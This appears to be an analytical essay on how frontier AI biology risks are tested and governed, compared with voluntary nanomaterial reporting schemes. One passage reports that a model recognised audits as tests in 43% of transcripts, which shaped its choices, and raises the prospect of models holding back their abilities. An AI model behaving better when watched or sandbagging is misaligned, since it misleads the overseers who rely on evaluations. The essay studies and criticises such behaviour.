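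The closest equivalent to a reference material is a fixed set of questions that human experts have also answered. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Such comparisons are fair only if people and models have similar resources. Anthropic also compares its models with 57 skilled people on an RNA sequence design task. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimated that the people had two to ten times more resources than the model, which was limited to about $50 worth of text. The model might have scored higher with a larger budget.

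AI tests are easy to repeat, but their scores can shift with small changes in method. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order although neither model had changed. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. That is reasonable, but it means the test cannot rank models this close together.

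A score can also be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past the checks run by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The test's automatic grading can pass a design that would not produce a working virus and reject an approach that might. Nanomaterial testers had a similar problem with the octanol-water partition coefficient.

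### A trial of laboratory skills

A model that beats virologists on written questions might still be of little help to a beginner in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

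The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being assigned to a group. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

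The five tasks together imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants practised with pipettes, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a virus that is not known to cause disease, and measured RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome measure was whether participants succeeded in all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

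| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio of success rates | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if this chance is below 5%. The main outcome was far from significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, but the difference was significant only among people who had attended at least 35 sessions.

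### What the trial can rule out

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but one more success would have made the two rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 of every 1,000 novices could complete the three tasks with the internet alone, that range corresponds to between about 16 and 173 of every 1,000 with AI. The trial therefore does not show that AI made no difference.

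The range is this wide mainly because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. By a standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting such a rise would have required around 500 people in each group.

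The trial gives a clearer estimate of how many novices succeeded with AI. Allowing for chance, the success rate in the AI group was probably between 2% and 13%, well below both forecasts. Mid-2025 models did not enable most beginners to complete this work in eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance that it helped at all. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the method after the trial, and the estimate concerns individual tasks more than the whole sequence.

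The AI group also got further before failing. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group succeeded, and the group learned to grow cells about six days sooner. These advantages could matter if a determined person had more than eight weeks. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

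The trial may overstate what a novice could do alone, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain supplies or join the tasks into one continuous project. It may also understate what a more skilled user could get from the same models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, was one of the trial's two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

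The result dates quickly because it applies to particular models. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues published their findings in February 2026 and noted that newer biology tools already made fewer of the errors that had held participants back. People may also have become better at using AI. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to models from mid-2025 and can't be assumed to hold for Mythos 5.2.

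### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and neither definition includes a number. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists otherwise needed to develop new weapons capable of such damage.

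Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident whether its recent models have crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it treats them as if they had and protects them accordingly. In June 2026, it decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the separate CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated definition of CB-2, the threshold for new weapons.

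In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the main evidence from the model's system card. Teams had 16 hours to complete one of two research tasks with the model's help, either on viruses that infect bacteria or on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 believed they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

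However, none of the teams' reports had so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant. It was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Someone might find a way around the weaknesses that make the current models fall short.

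A hypothetical example shows how such tests could miss a jump. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model gets nine steps right 95% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time. Its average score is 86%, but it completes the whole project only about 3% of the time. If a new model, or a clever user of the old one, raises the success rate on the tenth step to 95%, the chance of completing the project rises to about 60%. Testers who watched the average would see only a modest rise of nine points.

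The September review of Mythos 5.1 described weaknesses in how Anthropic reaches these decisions. It agreed that the model probably had not crossed CB-2, but noted that the decision depended heavily on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May. They also found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had not asked outsiders to assess the model's chemical and biological abilities before release.

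Outside evaluations can depend on the developer. METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

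A developer can rely less on a doubtful judgement by taking precautions early. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1's help with biology research that could also be used for weapons, although it had judged the model to be below CB-2. This resembles the Nano Risk Framework, under which firms were to assume a reasonable worst case when data were missing.

Precaution also hinders legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The company still barred work in sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology. If the blocks had mostly stopped harmless questions, Anthropic could loosen them at little risk, but the cut also shows how imprecise the original safeguards were.

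*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the existing thresholds and adding warning levels below them, based on whether a model removes particular bottlenecks. In the ten-step example, testers would watch the tenth step instead of the average. This would make decisions below a threshold easier to explain and check, though it would not determine how much risk to accept.

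### Models change and can detect tests

A batch of nanotubes can remain the same material for years after a laboratory tests it. The rat study of the nanotube MWCNT-7, published in 2016, is still relevant to anyone who handles it. Anthropic, by contrast, released Mythos 5.1 12 weeks after Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after that. METR judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, so a test of one version may be a poor guide to the next.

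Hong and colleagues took almost eight months from their first laboratory session to publication. Researchers who began a trial of Mythos 5 on the day of its release and kept to the same schedule would publish their results in February 2027, after at least two newer versions had come out.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during an audit of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the figures for three earlier models as 36%, 35% and 32%.

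Cheema's main objection was that Anthropic barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is, and one that holds back its abilities will seem further from a threshold than it is. The audit covered the model's conduct rather than its biological skill, so the 43% does not mean that its biology scores were wrong. *AI safety*, a news feed from AIAIAI.FYI, carried a report that OpenAI's newer models also increasingly detect tests and adapt their answers.

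Nanoparticles could change during a test too, for instance by clumping in a fish tank, but a chemist can measure the clumps and correct for them. Measuring test awareness requires reading a model's internal activity, which researchers still understand poorly.

AI developers have far more evidence than most nanomaterial firms, which had seldom tested their materials. Anthropic ran several kinds of biology test on Mythos 5.1, using outside experts, its own scientists and automated tasks. It could repeat many of them on the next model and track how the results change. A regulator who asked AI developers for existing data would receive much more than Defra or the EPA did, although the developers would have designed most of the tests and chosen the conditions.

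### Less mature, but developing faster

AI safety science is less mature on the most basic questions than nanotoxicology was in 2008. Toxicologists could explain from what they knew about asbestos why long nanotubes might cause harm, and could test the explanation in mice. AI researchers have few such explanations. They cannot reliably predict which abilities a new model will have, and have no equivalent of the mouse experiment for an attack that depends on a person's skill and intentions.

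AI safety is also further from agreed limits than nanomaterial safety. By 2013, American workplace safety officials could recommend a limit for carbon nanotubes of 1 microgram per cubic metre of air. Anthropic's thresholds for biology and for AI that speeds up AI research are verbal descriptions, and applying them takes judgement. Mowshowitz objected that the system card for Mythos 5.2 did not treat the AI research threshold as met. A day after the card came out, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

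One reason for optimism is that AI safety researchers are correcting their methods much faster than nanomaterial researchers did. The OECD's nanomaterial programme took about eight years to publish its dossiers, and the inhalation study of MWCNT-7 came eight years after the first injection studies with alarming results. In AI, Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial of its kind, published it within six months of the last session, and acknowledged that it was too small. Anthropic has publicly questioned one of its own tests, and outside reviewers could criticise its biology decision using details it had published.

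Fast research helps only if its results arrive while the models it studied are still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Nanomaterial regulators faced a similar choice, but the evidence they waited for was still useful when it came. A slow AI study may be out of date by the time it is published, while a quick automated test may miss what matters in a real laboratory.

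AI safety researchers do more testing than early nanomaterial researchers did, and their tests are easier to repeat, but they know less about what the results mean. More testing of the same kind may not close that gap. Researchers would need to show that scores on cheap tests predict what people can do in a laboratory, and that they still do when a new model replaces the old one.

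## What do the nanomaterial schemes predict for AI self-regulation?

A critic of voluntary AI safety frameworks could build an argument on the British and American nanomaterial schemes:

1. Both governments relied on voluntary reporting while the science of nanomaterial risk was immature.
2. Few companies reported, and those that did sent little hazard data.
3. Companies held back because reporting cost each of them something, the benefits were shared, no law was close, and nobody could measure who had done their part.
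4. Frontier AI developers face the same conditions.
5. Voluntary AI frameworks will therefore attract few companies and produce little expensive safety evidence, unless a law stands behind them.

Nobody seems to have published an argument from voluntary nanomaterial schemes to AI self-regulation. The nearest attempt is *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020), which draws on four fields, including nanotechnology. "Soft law" means rules that set expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. The article came out almost three years before the first frontier safety framework. Tournas and Bowman (2021) also reasoned from nanotechnology to AI in *AI Insurance*, but their subject was insurers. Dionne's study for Microsoft, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, covers the regulation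 of nanotechnology in general.

### How well the steps hold up

The history in steps 1 and 2 is well established. Estimates of how many companies could have taken part in the schemes were poor, but on any reasonable estimate, no more than about a fifth did.

The causes in step 3 are less certain because nobody has surveyed the companies that stayed away. Even the EPA's 33/50 programme, which had clear targets and a public register of emissions, attracted only 16% of the companies invited. Unsettled science may therefore have had little to do with low participation in the nanomaterial schemes. It probably did more to limit what participants could submit and how well officials could judge it. If so, AI companies could join voluntary schemes in large numbers and still produce evidence that nobody knows how to interpret.

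Step 5 also rests on only two schemes. Britain and the United States opened them 16 months apart, asked similar firms similar questions, offered little in return and had no law ready. Nanowerk (2013) called the American programme "a similar voluntary reporting scheme" to Britain's. Because all the suspected causes were present in both countries, comparing the two cannot show which ones mattered.

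The second scheme adds little evidence, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two hypotheses about voluntary schemes without a legal threat. On the pessimistic one, 90% of them fail. On the other, outcomes depend on design and luck, and half fail. One failure raises the probability of the pessimistic hypothesis from 50% to 64%, and a second, independent failure would raise it to 76%. But suppose the two schemes were so similar that, once the first had failed, the second had a 95% chance of failing on the pessimistic hypothesis and a 90% chance on the other. The second failure then raises the probability only to 66%.

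The nanomaterial schemes are more useful as a guide to what can go wrong with AI self-regulation than as a forecast of how many companies will join. A precedent can be useful even when the cases differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, and many of these lessons did not depend on a close resemblance. For example, one of the works concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The lesson is that rivals will not accept an agreement that locks in one country's lead, and it does not depend on AI resembling nuclear technology.

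### Do AI developers face the same incentives?

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument because AI developers differ from nanomaterial firms in most of the likely causes of low participation.

| Cause | Nanomaterial firms, 2006–2010 | Frontier AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size | Hundreds, many of them small | About 20 signatories, including some of the world's largest companies |
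| Reward for joining | A mention on a website and some advice | A better reputation with customers, staff and governments |
| Threat of law | Distant in Britain, mild in the United States | Laws in force in California and the EU, with more proposed |
| Trade secrets | A report could reveal a particle's size, coating or production method | A framework reveals little, but detailed test results can reveal more |
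| Legal exposure | A report could reveal a past breach | A precise promise can become enforceable |
| Public attention | Low, apart from a few alarming studies | High |
| Visibility of free riders | Almost none | High for missing frameworks, low for broken promises |

A company's incentive to join a voluntary scheme depends on both the number of companies and their size. In the earlier example with 300 small companies, one company's effect on the chance of a law was worth only $80 to it. If six AI developers instead faced a law that would cost each of them $40 million, and full participation would again cut the chance of it by 60 percentage points, each company that joined would lower the chance by 10 points and save itself an expected $4 million. Writing a framework and paying a small team to run tests might well cost less than that. But a company with this motive only needs to look responsible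 enough to prevent a law, which it might manage without making its models any safer.

Fear of legal trouble gave American nanomaterial firms a reason not to report at all, whereas it gives large AI developers in California a reason to write vague frameworks.

AI developers also face competitive pressure, which the table leaves out. A developer can easily join a voluntary scheme, but keeping its promises might mean delaying a model while competitors release theirs. The research institute RAND studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and doubted that AI companies could regulate their own security adequately because of this pressure.

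### Which prediction fits AI developers?

The argument from precedent combines two predictions, and one could be right even if the other is wrong. The first is that few AI companies will join a voluntary scheme. The second is that those that do join will describe their practices but will not pay for expensive hazard tests or publish the results.

The prediction of low participation has mostly failed for AI. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments (60%) have published a framework, including every leading American developer. This figure is not directly comparable with the nanomaterial figures, which measured participation among all the companies that might have joined, because the Seoul signatories had already made a public promise. A closer comparison is with the seven companies that had told the EPA by December 2008 that they would report. By the EPA's later count, at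 most two of them (29%) did. The numbers are very small, but AI companies seem to have kept this kind of promise more often.

The prediction about testing is half right. AI developers do pay for hazard tests, including biology exercises that occupy teams of experts for days, perhaps partly because many of these tests also have commercial value. A test of a model's skill in biology measures something drug companies will pay for, whereas a toxicity study can show only whether a nanomaterial has a drawback. If so, developers will neglect safety work without commercial value. The low scores for protecting model weights fit that pattern, though companies may also be keeping good security measures secret.

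Publication practices fit the prediction better. Developers release many results, but they decide what to redact, and none of the twelve frameworks guarantees outside evaluators the freedom to publish.

Because of this difference, a law requiring companies to hand over existing studies would get more from AI developers than the little it would have got from nanomaterial firms.

### The case for a regulatory backstop

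Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has defended soft law for years. But in *'Soft Law' Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (2014), he judged both participation in the voluntary nanotechnology programmes and their effects disappointing. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he warned that only the "good guys" comply with such programmes, and that vague wording makes compliance hard to measure. He still thought soft law necessary, because legislation could not keep up with AI.

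By August 2021, researchers at Marchant's university had collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they were carried out, according to his paper *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*. Most of these programmes were statements of general principle, so the figure may make the later frontier frameworks look weaker than they are. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rated the frontier companies' voluntary commitments "failing" on four of six aspects of legitimate governance and "strained" on the other two. It rated American regulation of AI in medical devices as strained on only one.

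AI companies have never really worked without the threat of legislation. EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the Seoul commitments were announced. The good response to those commitments is therefore no evidence that AI companies would have joined if, like British nanomaterial firms, they had faced no prospect of a law.

Supporters of a backstop can still see value in voluntary schemes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for frontier models but could help build the infrastructure for formal rules. *Soft Law and Nanotechnology* (2012) calls this the "precursive" function of soft law and gives the EPA's nanomaterial programme as an example. AI self-regulation has served this function better. California's legislature based SB 53 on frameworks that companies had already published, and the law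 took effect less than two and a half years after the first White House commitments. The EPA took more than nine years to move from its voluntary programme to a reporting rule in force.

The main argument against an early law is that it may be hard to correct. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes how American biotechnology companies lobbied for federal rules in the 1980s, partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The 1986 framework is still in place, although the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all ordered agencies to simplify it. Direct regulatory costs for a genetically modified product now exceed $35 million, which few small companies can afford. The French nanomaterial register is a milder warning, since it brought in many companies but little usable data. A backstop can make companies take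 part, but the people drafting it still need to know what information to ask for.

### A model of promises and punishment

Game theory offers another way to examine what a backstop does. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of companies racing to develop an AI product. Each company can pay for safety precautions or skip them and work faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example). The first to finish wins a large prize, and they share it if they tie. A company that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

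The table shows a company's average gain per round of the race, in arbitrary units, calculated from the model's formulas with a disaster risk of 60%.

| The company's choice | Competitor takes precautions | Competitor skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Skips precautions | 61.0 | 30.8 |

Each company gains more by skipping precautions, whatever its competitor does. Both therefore skip them and gain 30.8 each, although each would gain 51 if both took precautions.

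Companies skip precautions against their joint interest only at intermediate levels of risk. If a company that skips precautions moves *s* times as fast as one that takes them, two companies do better overall by both taking precautions once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But companies that copy whichever strategy is earning more will settle on precautions only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%.

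Han and colleagues then let companies promise to take precautions. The promise counts only if both companies make it. A competitor or an outside institution can slow down a company that breaks its promise, but a company that never promised goes unpunished. With effective punishment, careful behaviour became much more common in the range where it was needed. Where the risk was low, companies declined to promise and went fast, which was the better outcome in the model. Punishing every company that skipped precautions, promise or not, held back this low-risk work.

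The result depends on how much punishing a cheater slows the punisher. In one version, the cheater's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher still finishes first. In another, punishing the cheater stops the punisher completely, and some companies then make promises and break them.

The British and American nanomaterial schemes had no penalties, so they would have little chance of success in Han and colleagues' model. Anthropic's policy is to follow stricter standards in some situations where it can be confident that competitors do the same, which resembles the model's most successful strategy at moderate risk. But companies in the model know who has promised and can see who has cheated. Real frameworks are often too vague for companies to tell. A fine of $1 million would also hardly slow a large developer. The EU's power to order an AI model's withdrawal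 is closer to the punishment Han and colleagues had in mind.

The model also assumes that a disaster wipes out the reckless company's gains but harms nobody else. Its conclusion that low-risk races should run freely cannot be applied to an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm.

### The case that AI is too concentrated and too closely watched

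Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* compares six attempts by scientists or companies to control a dangerous technology themselves. The two most successful were the efforts of Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939–1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Self-governance seemed more likely when the danger was salient, the government looked ready to step in, the field was small, and gatekeepers and respected scientists supported it. Loke gives nanotechnology as an example of a field where the danger was not salient and self-governance failed.

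Several facts about the AI industry support the view that self-regulation will go differently there than it did for nanomaterials. A few companies train the most capable models, and their leaders have warned about the dangers. Anyone can look up which companies have published a safety framework. Large customers could add pressure, as drug companies did when they pushed makers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Four companies controlled 80% of the synthetic DNA market.

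Loke acknowledged the limits of the study, which began with 20 possible cases. Each received an hour or two of research and a subjective score, and many of the final six came from biotechnology. Loke also found it hard to separate the factors or tell how much each mattered. The findings are best treated as a list of plausible conditions.

AI development may not stay concentrated in a few companies. Loke cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought that the Asilomar agreement would be far harder to reach today because the field has grown and competition is more intense. Cheaper training methods could likewise bring more developers and more competition to AI. Journalists can also see at once that a company has no safety framework, but they cannot easily tell whether a company has followed one. The objection that AI is more concentrated and more closely watched than nanomaterials were is therefore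 convincing about participation, but much less so about compliance.

### Aviation and nuclear power as rival precedents

Industries other than nanotechnology also offer lessons for AI. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power, where industry groups have helped to improve safety. They drew four lessons from each and concluded that voluntary initiatives could serve an important function in AI as well.

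The Commercial Aviation Safety Team is a good example of what such an initiative can achieve. This voluntary American group brought together the whole industry, including the regulator. The trade magazine ISHN credits it with cutting the fatality rate, which had stopped improving, by more than 80% in less than ten years. Other changes in aviation probably contributed, but the result is far better than anything the nanomaterial schemes could show. Airlines and their staff also report problems through several voluntary programmes, which support a system connecting about 185 data sources, according to the aviation business association NATA (2018).

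In nuclear power, companies have a financial reason to watch one another. Reddy explains that under the Price-Anderson Act, every American reactor operator must help pay if the damage from a major accident anywhere in the country exceeds the private insurance. A careless operator can therefore cost all the others money. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island.

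Both industries were already strictly regulated. Airlines and reactors need a licence to operate, so the voluntary programmes added to the law and did not have to replace it. Simpson and colleagues addressed two of their seven recommendations to national regulators. Safety was also easier to measure, because investigators can count crashes and reconstruct how they happened. These cases are good evidence that companies will cooperate on safety when a regulator is present and one company's accident hurts the rest. They are weaker evidence about an industry that lacks either condition.

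AI developers have begun to share one another's risks in a small way, since restrictions like those on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were later placed on an OpenAI model. But the AI industry has no equivalent of the bill that nuclear companies share.

### Was nanotechnology steered well after all?

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study innovation, also urge AI developers to learn from nanotechnology, but they regard it as a success. In The Conversation, they recall that early nanotechnologists feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Officials and researchers involved a wide range of people, many without technical expertise. A 2003 American law supported this approach, and partnerships, agreed standards and work through the OECD followed. Maynard and Dudley believe these efforts helped nanotechnology to thrive. They criticise AI policymakers for listening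 mainly to company heads and technical experts.

This view has considerable merit. Two reporting schemes failed, but that does not show that everything else did. The feared backlash never came on a large scale, many useful products reached the market, and no wave of disease followed. Annual US federal spending on nanotechnology safety research rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010.

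Maynard and Dudley do not discuss those schemes, however, and they judge success by whether the technology was developed responsibly and kept the public's trust. The schemes were supposed to give regulators information about what was on sale and how dangerous it was. Nanotechnology could meet one standard without meeting the other. Maynard also co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, so he helped to lead the work he describes.

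Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream*, reviewed nearly 90 papers on the governance of nanotechnology and was less optimistic. Despite discussion of acting early, nanomaterials came to market under American laws written decades before for ordinary chemicals. Bosso thought fundamental reform unlikely without a perceived crisis, and noted that a 2010 news series on the dangers of nanoparticles attracted little public notice. Some of the calm that Maynard and Dudley attribute to engagement may have been lack of interest. For AI, wide consultation could help decide which risks matter and who should bear them, but it will not make a company hand over its test results.

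### The case for better design

The nanomaterial schemes had avoidable faults. Critics asked at the time for a shorter form, an amnesty, firm commitments and a legal deadline. A voluntary scheme with these features might have done much better, so the failure of the two nanomaterial schemes is weak evidence against well-designed ones.

In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to report, joining costs the company $12,000 if its report counts under a later law and an amnesty covers past breaches. If the chance of a law is only 10%, waiting costs $4,000, so the government would have to add a reward worth more than $8,000 to make joining cheaper. A well-designed scheme can therefore attract companies without a strong legal threat, but only if the reward is large enough.

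*A New Soft Law Approach to Nanotechnology Oversight*, by Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, proposed one such reward, a voluntary safety certificate that a company could show to customers. To earn it, a company would have had to disclose information, test for toxicity before sale, manage the risks and keep monitoring the product afterwards (Marchant, 2010). These requirements would have directly addressed the lack of hazard data. The certificate does not seem to have come into use, so nobody knows whether customers would have cared about it.

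### Design lessons for AI

A time limit is the easiest lesson to apply, because AI companies do respond to deadlines. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* notes that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 all published frameworks around the February 2025 summit, the deadline set in Seoul. But that deadline was for documents. To get evidence, governments would have to set dates for particular tests. The three years that Hansen and Tickner allowed for nanomaterials would also be very long for AI. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release about 14 versions of Mythos in that time.

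An independent baseline of companies is easy to create. METR already lists which signatories have a framework, though a full baseline would also include developers that never signed. Models are harder to count because companies never release some of them, and because the usual measure, the computing power used in training, is becoming less reliable. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that an ability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24 if the model does more computing each time it answers. That is a hundredth of the computing power at which California's law begins to apply. A useful baseline would therefore list models by what they can do and include those in internal use.

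Shared testing suits expensive studies that no single company wants to pay for. The laboratory trial with novices already worked partly in this way, since the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped to fund it. A large enough trial would need about 1,000 participants, or fewer than 170 for each of the Forum's six members. To avoid the gaps that sponsors left in the OECD's nanomaterial dossiers, AI companies should pay into a common fund and let independent researchers design the studies and publish the results.

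Protected disclosure would let a company report a problem without being punished for admitting it. The EPA offered nanomaterial firms confidentiality but not this protection, whereas aviation built part of its safety system on protected reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes growing agreement among experts that AI developers should report safety information to trusted bodies in government and industry. Protection makes most sense for near misses and for faults that a company discovers on its own. If it also covered serious harm or deliberate concealment, companies could use it to escape responsibility.

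*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes a legal reward for developers. A company could volunteer to have a private body check whether it meets a high standard of care. In return, people harmed when a user misuses the company's model could not sue the company for damages. This protection is worth far more to a company than a mention on the EPA's website, and it would probably attract participants. It would also leave some victims without compensation. Private bodies that compete for customers might be too lenient with them, so the proposal depends on how well those bodies are supervised.

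The need for outside checks is the most important of these lessons and the hardest to apply voluntarily. Marchant suggested in 2019 that insurers could require AI companies to manage their risks, as some had done in nanotechnology. Tournas and Bowman write that Munich Re, Swiss Re and Lloyd's published early reports on the dangers of nanotechnology, and that in 2010 an American insurer launched NanoShield, a policy for nanomaterial manufacturers. The policy no longer seems to be on sale, perhaps because nobody had made a large public claim for harm to health. Insurers set their prices largely from past claims, so they may help more with common AI failures than with a catastrophe that has never happened.

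Technical tools could make outside checks easier. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor models in use, verify claims about them or enforce limits on them, and found that 15 could be built on technology already in commercial operation. But these tools work reliably only if the company running the model cooperates. METR could review Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic gave it access. A developer with something to hide could refuse unless outside reviewers had a legal right of access.
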